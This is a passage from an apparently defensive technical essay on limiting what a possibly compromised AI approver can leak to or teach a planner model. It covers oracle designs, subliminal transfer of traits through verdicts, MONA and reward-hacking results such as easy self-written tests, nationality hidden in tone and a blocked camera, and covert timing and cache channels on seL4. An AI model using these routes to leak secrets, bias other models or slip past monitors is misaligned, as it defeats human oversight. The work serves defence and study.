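Without commitment, the approvals are what economists call cheap talk. The approver would gain by approving the other 40 bad purchases too. The manager knows this and ignores every approval, so purchases fall from 60 to zero. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) explains the general reason. If an uncommitted adviser's preferences don't depend on the facts, every message it uses must bring it the same benefit, or it would always send the better one. An approver that wants only purchases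 would therefore never reject if approval led to a purchase and rejection didn't.

Cheap talk can still convey information when interests partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an adviser who knows a number, such as how many pallets a warehouse needs, and wants the listener to choose a different number. The adviser reports only a range that contains the true number, and the ranges can be narrower when the adviser and listener want similar things. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) finds that an adviser whose wishes don't depend on the facts can gain credibility by making its self-serving claims less informative. An approver that wants the spare part to go somewhere, but doesn't care where, has no reason to lie about the warehouse if it can name any of the eight.

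Real approvers fall between these cases. A language model with fixed weights can't change its rule from day to day, although it may behave differently when it detects a test. A long record also helps, because a manager who has seen the results of thousands of approvals knows roughly how often they turn out well. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) notes that, under some conditions, an adviser with a reputation to maintain can do nearly as well as a committed one.

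Commitment doesn't have to be complete either. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers an official report that follows an announced rule only some of the time and otherwise says whatever the sender likes. Suppose an attacker sometimes overwrites the approver's answers with "approve". The announced rule can make up for this by approving fewer bad purchases, so the total stays at 60 as long as the rule decides at least 4/7 of cases. Below 4/7, even a rule that rejects every bad purchase can't keep the chance that an approved purchase is good at 50%, so the manager stops buying and the total drops straight from 60 to zero.

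The approver also has to know what the manager believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know how common guilt is. Suppose only 25 of the 100 purchases were good and the manager knew it. If the approver still approved 3 in 7 of the bad ones, an approved purchase would have a 44% chance of being good, and the manager would again buy nothing.

The company can't count on such mistakes, but Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that an adviser never gains more without commitment than with it. So 60 purchases is an upper limit for a rational manager, whatever the approver's reputation or skill.

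The manager can lower that limit by committing too. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if both sides can commit, the manager can force complete honesty by refusing to buy whenever any doubt remains. The company could adopt a milder public rule and stop following the approver if too many approved purchases turn out badly:

| Share of approved purchases that must be good | Purchases | Bad purchases | Bits per answer |
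|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 43 | 13 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 0.88 |

As the rule gets stricter, the approver's influence falls and the information it conveys rises, so a limit on bits would favor a looser rule. The strictest rule is impractical because an honest approver would break it with a single mistake. A rule of 90% seems more workable, though the manager would have to turn down some purchases that are probably good.

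### The planner's control of the options

The planner has a different kind of influence because it decides what the approver can approve. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyse this power for public budgets. An agency that wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept it or fall back on a spending level fixed by law.

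Suppose the planner and the approver disagree about how much stock a warehouse should hold. Stock is measured in truckloads above or below the approver's ideal, so the approver wants 0, the planner wants 10 and the current level is −4. The approver approves any proposed level that is at least as close to 0 as the current one.

If the proposal is rejected, the stock stays at −4, so the approver will accept any level from −4 to 4. The planner has this information and proposes 4, the level in that range closest to its own ideal. Approval leaves the stock 4 truckloads from the approver's ideal, as far as before, but 8 truckloads closer to the planner's.

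The approver answers honestly in this case, but its answer carries no information because the planner could already predict it with certainty. Being able to reject the proposal also helps the approver little, because rejection leaves in place a level that it rates as low as the proposed one.

The planner's power depends on how bad the current level is. If the stock were at −1, the planner could get only 1, but if it were at −10, the planner could get its ideal of 10. Romer and Rosenthal prove the same pattern for votes. In Oregon, the amount a school district could spend without voters' approval depended on its budget in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts where this amount was low would approve larger budgets, other things being equal, but had not yet tested this. They also warned that making agencies justify their whole budget from zero could strengthen the agencies, because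 legislators would be afraid to let important programmes lapse.

The agency in their model can't control the fallback. A planner may be able to change it by letting stock run low before making a proposal, which would give the planner more power than the model predicts. The planner also has to find out what the approver will accept, but it can do this by trial and error with 500 answers a day.

Control over the options can work on groups as well as individuals. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, in a range of circumstances, controlling only the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision. Adding more approvers may therefore do little to limit a planner's influence if the planner still chooses every option.

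### Counter-proposals and competing planners

If the approver could replace the planner's figure with its own, it would choose 0 and the planner's advantage would disappear, but the approver could also send more information over the link. With whole truckloads from −10 to 10, it could give 21 different answers instead of two, each carrying up to 4.4 bits. A compromised approver could then send the key in 30 answers instead of 128.

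A second planner can achieve the same result with less leakage. Suppose its target level is −10, and the approver picks whichever proposal it prefers. If the first planner proposes 4, the second can win with −3. The first can then win with 2, and so on until both propose 0. Choosing between two proposals takes 1 bit, or 1.58 bits if the approver can also reject both.

The two planners must have different goals. If both aim for 10, neither gains by proposing less than 4, so the approver receives the same bad proposal twice. Two copies of one model would probably have this problem unless the company rewarded each for having its own proposal accepted.

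The approver could also commit to a stricter rule, such as rejecting anything more than 1 truckload from its ideal. A planner that believed this would propose 1. If the planner didn't believe it and proposed 4, the approver would have to leave the warehouse short of stock to show that it would enforce the rule. This may be worthwhile when the two deal with each other every day, but not if an empty shelf would stop a factory.

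### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers what to do with a completely untrusted oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it.

Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list, $L$, that contains no such answer. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no. For longer answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

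The oracle is safe because every answer on the list is safe. Keeping answers short helps exclude messages that do harm by persuading a reader, but even a short answer like "approve" doesn't belong on the list if it releases a bank transfer to a thief.

Answers that are safe one at a time may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people can trust messages of at most 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. People could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the oracles could instead each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, and rewarding the oracle only for its current answer so that it has no reason to plan ahead. The company's approver gives 500 answers a day, many before anyone knows how the earlier ones turned out.

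Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against questions where the answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. If an oracle predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy it and make the prediction true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that an oracle free to phrase its own answers may pick the wording most likely to make its prediction come true. An approver's answers always affect the outcome, because a shipment leaves only if the approver says yes. If it says no, nobody finds out whether the shipment would have gone well, so an approver can keep a good record by rejecting anything risky.

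Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this problem. Occasionally an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone through those answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which changed when the predictions became public. Its error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read its answers.

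The company could copy this by hiding five of the approver's verdicts a day, deciding those cases by coin toss, and rewarding the approver only for how well its hidden verdicts matched the results of the proposals that went ahead. It could do this only for proposals where it can accept either approval or rejection.

### When both answers are safe

"Approve" is safe if the company could tolerate the worst proposal the form allows, since a compromised approver might approve it and a clever planner might get it past an honest one. "Reject" is safe if the company could tolerate the consequences of doing nothing.

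People often overlook the second condition because refusing seems cautious. But if refusal does serious harm, a compromised approver can cause that harm with a single rejection, or threaten to. The planner also gains power, because an honest approver will accept a poor proposal to avoid the worse harm of refusing. Because the gateway treats late answers as rejections, anyone who can delay the approver can cause the same harm.

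For each kind of decision, the company can write down the worst result of either answer and who chose the options:

| Proposal | Worst result of "approve" | Worst result of "reject" | Who chose the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move pallets between warehouses | A wasted trip | A late delivery | The planner |
| Pay a new supplier in advance | The money is gone | A late order | The planner, perhaps after an email from the supplier |
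| Restart the cooling in a medicine store | Wasted electricity | Spoiled medicine | The planner, after a temperature alarm |
| Turn on the sprinklers | Ruined stock | The building burns down | The planner, after a smoke alarm |

An approval-only interface suits the first decision. For the second, the company can make "approve" safer by limiting the payment or holding it until the goods arrive.

The third needs a different solution. It is better to let a thermostat restart the cooling without asking anyone. If the company instead reversed the question, so that the cooling restarts unless the approver agrees to leave it off, a compromised approver could spoil the medicine by approving instead of rejecting. Neither answer is safe for the sprinklers, so that decision should stay with the fire system and the people on site, and the approver should at most advise them.

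The company then has to assess series of answers in the same way. One late delivery is harmless, but 25 rejections in a row could empty a warehouse, and 30 small advance payments could add up to a large theft. An alert when any warehouse receives several rejections in a row would catch the first problem, and a daily cap on total payments would limit the second.

The last column shows where the planner has the power that Romer and Rosenthal describe. If the planner wrote the only proposal and rejecting it would do serious harm, the company should get a second proposal from a different model or a person before deciding. The company should also check how the situation arose, because a planner that lets the stock run out has determined both the proposal and what happens if it is rejected.

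## Approvals used as training feedback

So far, each verdict has only decided whether one action goes ahead. The company could also train the planner on saved verdicts, so that it proposes more of what the approver accepts. A biased verdict then changes the planner's weights as well as sending one shipment to the wrong place. The change remains after the company replaces the approver, and it appears in every copy of the planner.

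Policy-gradient training is a common way to use approvals as feedback. An approved proposal earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The training procedure subtracts the average reward from each proposal's reward to get its advantage, then makes proposals with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the approver accepts 95% of proposals, an approval has an advantage of 0.05 and a rejection has −0.95, so training weights each rejection 19 times as heavily as each approval.

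Training doesn't weaken the limits on leaking secrets, because the new weights can't reveal more about the cryptographic key than the verdicts did. But it lets the approver pass on a disposition, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

### About one bit per episode

An episode is one attempt at a task, ending in a reward. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that policy-gradient training gains only about one bit from each. Let $R$ be the unknown rule that decides the rewards, which here is the approver's. The update to the weights, $G$, is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on the planner's weights and the text it wrote, both fixed before the approver answered, so anything new about $R$ has to come through the advantage:

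$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(\text{advantage})$$

If the approver can give only two verdicts, each one gives the planner at most 1 bit of information, and none if the approver always gives the same answer.

In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits of feedback. Adjusting a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion of the model's own. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through this kind of training, went through 5.3 million episodes, so its feedback supplied at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. The limit of one bit per episode applies to policy-gradient methods, and other kinds of reinforcement learning may extract more.

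The company's planner would receive far less. At a 5% rejection rate, a month's 15,000 verdicts carry at most about 4,300 bits, the size of a 540-character paragraph. That is far smaller than the weights of a large model, but enough to tell a capable model to favour one supplier except when an inspector is watching.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency (2026)*, an essay that describes itself as speculative, tries to explain why so few bits can have such large effects. It argues that most of what a model learns from each word when it is first trained to predict text has little to do with any particular task, whereas every bit of reward concerns the task, so ten rounds of updates can produce strong gains. This works only if the model is already close to the desired behaviour, the essay adds, because rewards carry far too little information to teach a language from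 scratch. Lecture notes from MIT similarly suggest that hidden traits in training data amplify tendencies the model already has.

A planner trained on millions of business documents can already favour a supplier, so the verdicts only need to make it do so more often.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes subliminal learning, an effect the researchers first reported and named in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences also became fonder of owls, even though the researchers had filtered out references to the trait.

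The effect depended heavily on the pairing of teacher and student models. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both started from the same partly trained model.

A teacher that writes the training data can pass much more information to the student than an approver can. Magistrali and colleagues estimate the teacher's capacity at hundreds of bits per example. They asked whether a trait could still reach the student if the student wrote the numbers and another model only chose among them.

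### A judge that loves cats

Magistrali and colleagues used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge's instructions said that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers calculated how much these instructions raised the probability that the judge assigned to each continuation. They labelled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as dispreferred.

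They then trained students in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to imitate the preferred list. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the student more likely to produce the preferred list relative to the dispreferred one. The third method applies fine-tuning and then DPO. For each method, they also trained a student with the labels swapped, which should show a weaker preference for the animal if the labels carry the preference.

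The table gives the difference in score between students with normal labels and students with swapped labels. The score is based on how likely the student is to choose the target animal from a list of five. The bottom row compares an unbiased control with a student from the older method, in which the biased model writes the numbers.

| Training method | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.22 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
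| DPO | 13.34 | 13.24 | 1.36 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 6.57 | 12.13 | 4.48 |
| Biased model writes the numbers | 6.52 | 1.40 | 4.64 |

DPO had a large effect for cats and lions. For cats, it produced a rise of 5.47 with normal labels, slightly smaller than the older method's 6.52. The gap between DPO's results with normal and swapped labels is twice the older method's figure, but only because it also includes a fall of 7.87 with swapped labels. For lions, the rise with normal labels was 9.51, much larger than the older method's 1.40.

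The effect was weak for pandas. After DPO, the student with normal labels favoured pandas more than the student with swapped labels did on only 52% of questions, which is about chance. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how much the judge initially favoured the animal. For all three animals, a second round of fine-tuning widened the gap between the two students, while a second round of DPO narrowed it.

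These results warrant some caution because the researchers chose the three animals after preliminary tests and trained one student per condition. Their error margins cover variation across the 50 test questions but not across repeated training runs.

The link could also carry more than the one bit per sample that the paper describes. There are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst from five lists, so each choice can carry $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits, and the 30,000 examples used for DPO could carry about 130,000 bits. The researchers also used the judge's internal probabilities rather than a stated opinion, and subtracted those of a neutral judge, which isolates the bias in a way no ordinary approver would.

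An appendix describes a test closer to approval. The student wrote two lists, and the judge chose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences", an answer that carries at most 1 bit. With the same judge as before, the student trained on normal labels favoured the target animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Chance would give about 50%, so the preference moved in the wrong direction. A judge with the bias trained into its weights did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. One-bit verdicts can evidently change a student, but neither judge reliably moved its preferences in the intended direction.

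### Reinforcement learning from a judge's scores

Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* tests a more common form of training with many more repetitions. The student writes eight lists for each prompt, and the judge scores each one. Training compares each score with the other seven and makes the higher-scoring lists more likely. The student never sees anything the judge wrote.

The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each had a judge built from the same model, and either an instruction or extra training made the judge favour a particular animal. The lists contained either invented words or decimal numbers. With six pairs of animals, this made 48 versions of the experiment.

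For each version, Kim and Choi trained between 8 and 28 pairs of students. The two students in a pair started from the same weights, but their judges preferred different animals, such as sloths and lemurs. Comparing the two students cancels out the changes that any judge would cause, which were often several times larger than the effect of the judge's preferred animal.

Two versions failed before training because the students broke the rules for the lists too often. In 17 of the other 46, the preference moved in the judge's direction by more than chance could easily explain, and an eighteenth narrowly missed that standard. Six of these 18 used only numbers. The experiment detected no transfer in the other 28 versions, which doesn't prove there was none.

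The shifts were small. In the median of the 18 versions, the paired students differed by about 6% in the odds they gave to one animal's name over the other's. At that difference, if one student were evenly split between sloths and lemurs, the other would choose sloths 51.5% of the time. The largest difference in odds was 18%.

To check the cause, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges. They split the reward into the average of the two scores, $c$, and half their difference, $s$, and trained on

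$$r=c+\alpha s$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the original reward, and $\alpha=0$ removes only the part on which the judges disagree. In both versions tested, $\alpha=0$ eliminated the transfer, although the students changed as much overall as before. This is strong evidence that the preference was transmitted through the scores.

### Where a preference gets lost

Kim and Choi explain the mixed results with four stages. A preference can fail to get through at any of them.

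| Stage | What has to happen | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | The judge's animal affects its scores | 45 of 46 versions |
| Absorption | The favoured lists are ones that push the student towards that animal | Varied widely, sometimes in reverse |
| Transfer | The pushes add up over 80 updates | 18 of 46 versions |
| Behaviour | The student's answers change | 2 of the 12 versions in which they sampled answers |

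The two changes in behaviour were each under 1 percentage point, and neither remains significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The second stage explains why a preference for sloths can travel in a list of numbers. Let $d(x)$ be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list $x$. Let $k(x)$ measure how far the student's preference moves towards sloths when training makes that list more likely. For one small update with learning rate $\eta$, the preference shifts by about

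$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_x d(x)\,k(x)$$

If the sloth judge favours lists with a high $k$, the sum is positive and the student moves towards sloths. If the judge's preferences are unrelated to $k$, the terms cancel. The student can move towards sloths even if the lists mean nothing to a person, because changing the weights to make one text more likely also changes the probability of other texts.

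With invented words, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name. With numbers, having the name in the instructions made them favour larger or smaller ones. Judges told to hate the animal kept most of those number preferences, and transfer still occurred in three of the six versions tested, compared with five when judges were told to love it. Much of the signal therefore came from the presence of the animal's name rather than from anything like a wish to spread a preference.

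Transfer failed at the absorption step when the judge's model was changed. When each student had a judge from the other model family, the animal still affected the scores, but the judge favoured different lists, and none of the 46 versions met the standard for transfer. The standard was also not met in any of 16 tests with larger judges, including some from the student's own family.

### From scores to verdicts

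These judges gave graded scores, which can carry more information than an approval. Replacing the scores with ranks did not noticeably change transfer in the two versions Kim and Choi tested. Eight lists have 40,320 possible orders, so a ranking can carry up to 15.3 bits, about twice the 8 bits in eight yes-or-no verdicts.

They did not test verdicts, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect from them. The judge's animal accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judge's total effect on the scores. An influence that small would again change verdicts only on borderline proposals. And if the company's planner wrote eight proposals for each job, each with an independent 5% chance of rejection, the approver would accept all eight 66% of the time. Those groups would provide no training signal, since no proposal did better than the rest.

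More verdicts could make up for a weak signal. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started with 740,000 existing pairs of responses, each marked with the better one. They used a method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) to keep the 25,000 pairs whose marks agreed most with a chosen instruction. The selecting model only determined whether each pair was kept, which is the same choice as approve or reject. It did not write any text or change any marks.

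One instruction described an assistant that always agrees with the user, and another described an evil AI that wants people to suffer. Training on the selected pairs increased the corresponding trait in all five students, including four unrelated to the model that selected the pairs. Training on randomly selected pairs did not have the same effect.

Choosing 25,000 pairs from 740,000 can carry about 158,000 bits, and the company's approver would need four years to make that many decisions. The selection also used exact probabilities to find the most useful pairs, which an approver deciding one proposal at a time might not be able to do. But the result shows that limiting a model to yes-or-no choices does not stop it from passing on a serious trait.

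### Preferences and goals

An approver can pass on a preference about its own work without using a hidden signal. Suppose one eighth of borderline proposals involve a certain supplier. The approver accepts all of those and rejects 23% of the others, so its overall rejection rate on borderline cases stays at 20%. Training then rewards the planner for choosing that supplier. An inspector who checked only the overall rate would miss this, but one who sorted a month's cases by supplier would find about 188 proposals for the favoured supplier and no rejections. An honest approver would have rejected about 38 of them.

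Subliminal learning is harder to catch because the preference being passed on concerns something other than the proposals. The approver's rewards for certain quantities of pallets might change the planner's attitude towards a supplier that none of the proposals mention. The evidence that approvals can do this is strongest for simple preferences. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits and that more complex ones need further research.

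Kim and Choi gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They ran 12 versions with 40 pairs of students each. By the end of training, six versions showed a shift, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The clearest case was a Qwen student that came to describe itself as harsher, although the lists it wrote contained neither "harsh" nor "gentle", but its implied choices between the two descriptions moved by less than 1 percentage point.

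Pursuing a goal requires more of a model than having a preference. A planner would have to recognise opportunities in different situations, choose steps whose benefits come later and keep going when something blocks it. Hu and colleagues came closest to testing this with their evil AI, but they measured its students' answers to open questions. None of these experiments tested whether a student would carry out a plan over many actions.

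A goal could cross the link despite its size. If the planner already has the skills to pursue the goal, training may only need to make the planner more likely to use them. But a judge can't count on this happening. In Kim and Choi's experiments, even the direction sometimes reversed during training, and a goal that depended on several traits changing together would have more ways to fail.

### Rewarding each step on its own

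Training on approvals also gives the planner a reason to manipulate the approver. For example, a planner rewarded for its monthly total of approvals might let a warehouse run low on stock, because the approver will then accept an order it would otherwise reject. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove that incentive.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives action $a$ in situation $s$ credit only for its immediate reward, $r^I$, and the overseer's approval, $r^A$:

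$$\text{choose }a\text{ to maximise }\;r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The planner can still learn to prepare for next month, but only in ways the overseer considers sensible. Letting stock run low would earn no reward from the large order it later makes possible.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, with the same feedback for both:

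- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, so poor programs passed. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate set of good ones.
- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision. With ordinary training, the model hid it in the tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
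- A simple simulated agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The loan experiment is especially relevant because the model developed its hidden code through ordinary training, without anyone suggesting it, and a monitor that read every word almost never flagged a problem.

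MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and that decision determined the approval for the rewritten text. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox (2026)* reproduces the published camera result and treats MONA as closer to ordinary training the more approval depends on outcomes. The company should therefore save the approver's original verdict and not revise it after the goods arrive.

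The drawback is that the planner can't learn a good strategy that the approver doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose risks they consider limited, but think researchers should study it before more capable systems arrive.

MONA also leaves the planner with an incentive to mislead the approver within a single proposal, and it does not protect against a biased approver. Kim and Choi's students earned a separate reward for each list, with no later steps to plan for, and still acquired the preference. If anything, MONA makes the approver's biases more important, because the approver's judgement replaces evidence from results.

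### Frozen planners, different models and mixed judges

The surest remedy is to freeze the planner by never using the verdicts to change its weights. Approvals then only decide which actions go ahead, and they can't influence the planner subliminally through training. The company has to apply the rule to later versions too, since a developer might train the next planner on old approval records. It should also limit how much of its own approval record the planner can read, because models can adapt to examples in their instructions even when their weights don't change. The drawback is that the planner keeps proposing things the approver will reject.

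If the company does want to train on verdicts, it can build the planner and approver from different model families. Kim and Choi's results support this, but they show a reduction in risk, not a guarantee. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on a biased teacher's numbers and found some transfer in every type of pairing they tested, including models from different families. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than any unbiased control:

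| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different families | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, the preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Both channels carry far more information than a verdict, so Tang and colleagues' figures probably overstate the danger for the company. Hu and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because yes-or-no selection alone affected four unrelated models. Using different model families also does not protect against an approver that openly favours a supplier.

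The company could also mix judges. Kim and Choi's $\alpha=0$ test amounts to averaging two judges with different favourite animals, and it removed the transfer. The company won't usually know which preferences to cancel, though. If it picks one of five approvers at random for each proposal and one is biased, that approver's average influence falls to a fifth. This helps against a strong bias, but in Kim and Choi's tests, preferences that made up only a few percent of the judges' scores still transferred. Five copies of one model might also share a bias, which averaging would preserve.

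The company can also examine the verdicts before training on them. Hu and colleagues' method searches for a written instruction that would make a model agree with the training data. When the data came from a model told to love an animal, 18 of 20 searches produced an instruction that named the animal. On the selected response pairs, at least one of three searches revealed the trait for almost every student, while searches on random pairs almost always gave generic instructions. The method was much less reliable when the researchers created the bias by altering the teacher's internal activations, so finding no bias wouldn't prove the verdicts safe.

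Whatever it chooses, the company should compare each newly trained planner with the original one, not just with last month's. A shift of 1 percentage point a month towards a supplier would always stay within a monthly limit of 2 points, but would add up to 12 points in a year.

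## Measuring the leak and certifying the system

The company's limit of 500 bits a day depends on a gateway that sends one of two words exactly 10 seconds after each proposal. If the gateway is sometimes late, or passes on an error message, the limit fails, possibly without anyone noticing. The company has to measure the running system to find out whether this happens. It can also measure how much information a particular approver leaks in practice, which may be far less than the limit.

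### Two tests with different senders

In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured leaks on seL4, a small operating system kernel built for high security. They wrote a program that leaked on purpose to another program on the same computer, and they used real encryption software that leaked by accident across a network.

The company needs both kinds of test. In the first, it replaces the approver with a short program that tries to push known bits through the gateway, using verdicts, delays, errors and every other path in its matrix. This measures what the interface allows. Because the program takes the model's place, a model that behaves well only during tests can't distort the result.

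In the second test, the company puts the real approver back, plants different secrets in its files and checks whether the answers change. This measures what the approver reveals under the test conditions, but does not show what a compromised approver could do.

### From trials to a number

Both tests follow the same steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as the eight possible audits.
2. Run many trials with each input and record everything the planner could observe.
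3. Build the channel matrix, which gives the probability of each output for each input. If output $o$ appears $n_{i,o}$ times in $N$ trials with input $i$, the estimate is $n_{i,o}/N$.
4. Calculate the capacity from the matrix and multiply it by the number of uses a day.
5. Compare the result with what a channel with no leak would show after the same number of trials.

Suppose the test proposal would empty warehouse 3. The approver rejects it in 95% of trials when audit 3 is next, and in 5% of trials when another audit is next. The capacity is then $1-H(0.05)=0.71$ bits. A sender would reach it by using the two cases equally often. In normal use, audit 3 is next only one time in eight, so the planner learns 0.35 bits on average.

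The fifth step matters because random variation looks like a leak. An approver that ignored the schedule and rejected 5% of proposals might still reject four out of 100 with one audit planted and seven out of 100 with another. With $a$ inputs, $b$ outputs and $M$ trials in total, a channel with no leak will on average appear to carry about

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2M\ln 2}\text{ bits per use}$$

For eight audits and two verdicts, the formula gives these figures:

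| Trials with each audit | Apparent leak per answer | Apparent leak per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0063 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.00063 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.000063 bits | 0.03 bits |

After 100 trials with each audit, a perfectly safe approver would appear to reveal the next audit every day. The error is much larger if the planner can also see the timing. With 1,000 delays and two verdicts, there are 2,000 possible outputs. If the delays vary widely, a safe approver would still appear to leak 63 bits a day even after 10,000 trials with each audit. A fixed release time therefore makes the system easier to measure as well as safer.

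To handle this, Cock and colleagues averaged the measured results over all inputs, which removes any difference between inputs, and simulated 1,000 matrices from that average. If the real matrix showed a higher capacity than all 1,000, they concluded that the leak was almost certainly real. The company could use a simpler method, repeatedly shuffling its recorded answers among the planted audits and recalculating each time.

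A result below the threshold means only that any leak is too small to detect with that number of trials, so the channel may still be open.

### A leak through the cache

In Cock and colleagues' main experiment, two programs, a sender and a receiver, took turns on one processor and shared its cache, a small, fast memory. The sender filled some of the cache with its own data, which pushed out the receiver's. The receiver then worked through its data for a millisecond and counted how much it covered. The more the sender had pushed out, the less the receiver covered.

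The sender had 32,768 settings and the receiver's count could take about 45,000 values, so the matrix had roughly 1.5 billion cells. On a processor released in 2012, each count carried about 7 bits, and the channel carried 2,400 bits a second. At that rate, the example's 128-bit key would take about a twentieth of a second to send.

Cock and colleagues then divided the cache so that neither program could push out the other's data. A plot of the new matrix looked like noise, but the calculated leak was still 27 bits a second, and none of the simulated leak-free matrices exceeded 15. They traced part of this leak to another shared memory, which the processor uses to look up addresses. Clearing that memory at every switch cut the rate to 25 bits a second, with a leak-free threshold of 13. They couldn't find the source of the remaining leak, which could carry the key in about five seconds.

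Finding a leak this small took about 230 million observations, or 200 hours of running time. The whole project took about 2,000 hours over a year.

The same team also tried ending each program's turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, which takes away the receiver's clock. This cut the leak from 1,400 bits a second to 0.1 on a processor from 2005. On the one from 2012, the leak fell only from 2,400 bits a second to 400, because that processor ended each turn slightly late and the sender could influence how late.

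The result also depends on what the receiver measures. On a third processor, dividing the cache seemed to leave a leak of only 5 bits a second. When the researchers counted processor cycles instead of the amount of data covered, they measured 2,900 bits a second on the same system. A measured capacity is a lower bound, because an attacker may build a better receiver than the testers did.

The network experiment resembles the company's gateway more closely. A server took slightly longer to reject one encrypted message than another, and the attacker tried to identify the message from a single response time. The attacker was right almost every time from a neighbouring machine, and more than 60% of the time from a machine in Oregon, 12,000 kilometres from the server in Sydney. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

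The software's official fix was meant to make both cases take equally long, but a neighbouring machine could still guess correctly 62% of the time. Releasing every response after a set delay reduced this to 57%. Cock and colleagues didn't find the cause of the remaining difference. The example's planner, whose clock is precise only to 10 milliseconds, would not be able to read so small a difference from one answer, but a planner with a better clock might be able to use it.

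### Before and after time protection

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, built a more thorough defence into seL4. It separates programs into security domains and works in several ways:

- Each domain gets its own part of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel.
- The kernel clears the smaller memories whenever it switches between domains.
- Every switch takes the same time, because clearing a cache takes longer if the last program left more data in it.
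- Each domain receives only its own interrupts, which are signals from devices such as timers.

An experiment shows why a separate copy of the kernel helps. Two programs had separate parts of the cache but shared one kernel. The sender signalled by choosing which kernel service to call, and the receiver detected which parts of the kernel's code had entered the cache. This carried 395 bits a second. Giving each program its own kernel cut the leak from 0.79 bits per signal to 0.0006, which Ge and colleagues treat as negligible.

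The table gives some of their other results in millibits, or thousandths of a bit, per observation. The last column gives the threshold for each protected channel, which they found by shuffling the data 100 times. A measurement above the threshold is evidence of a leak.

| Channel | Unprotected | Protected | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
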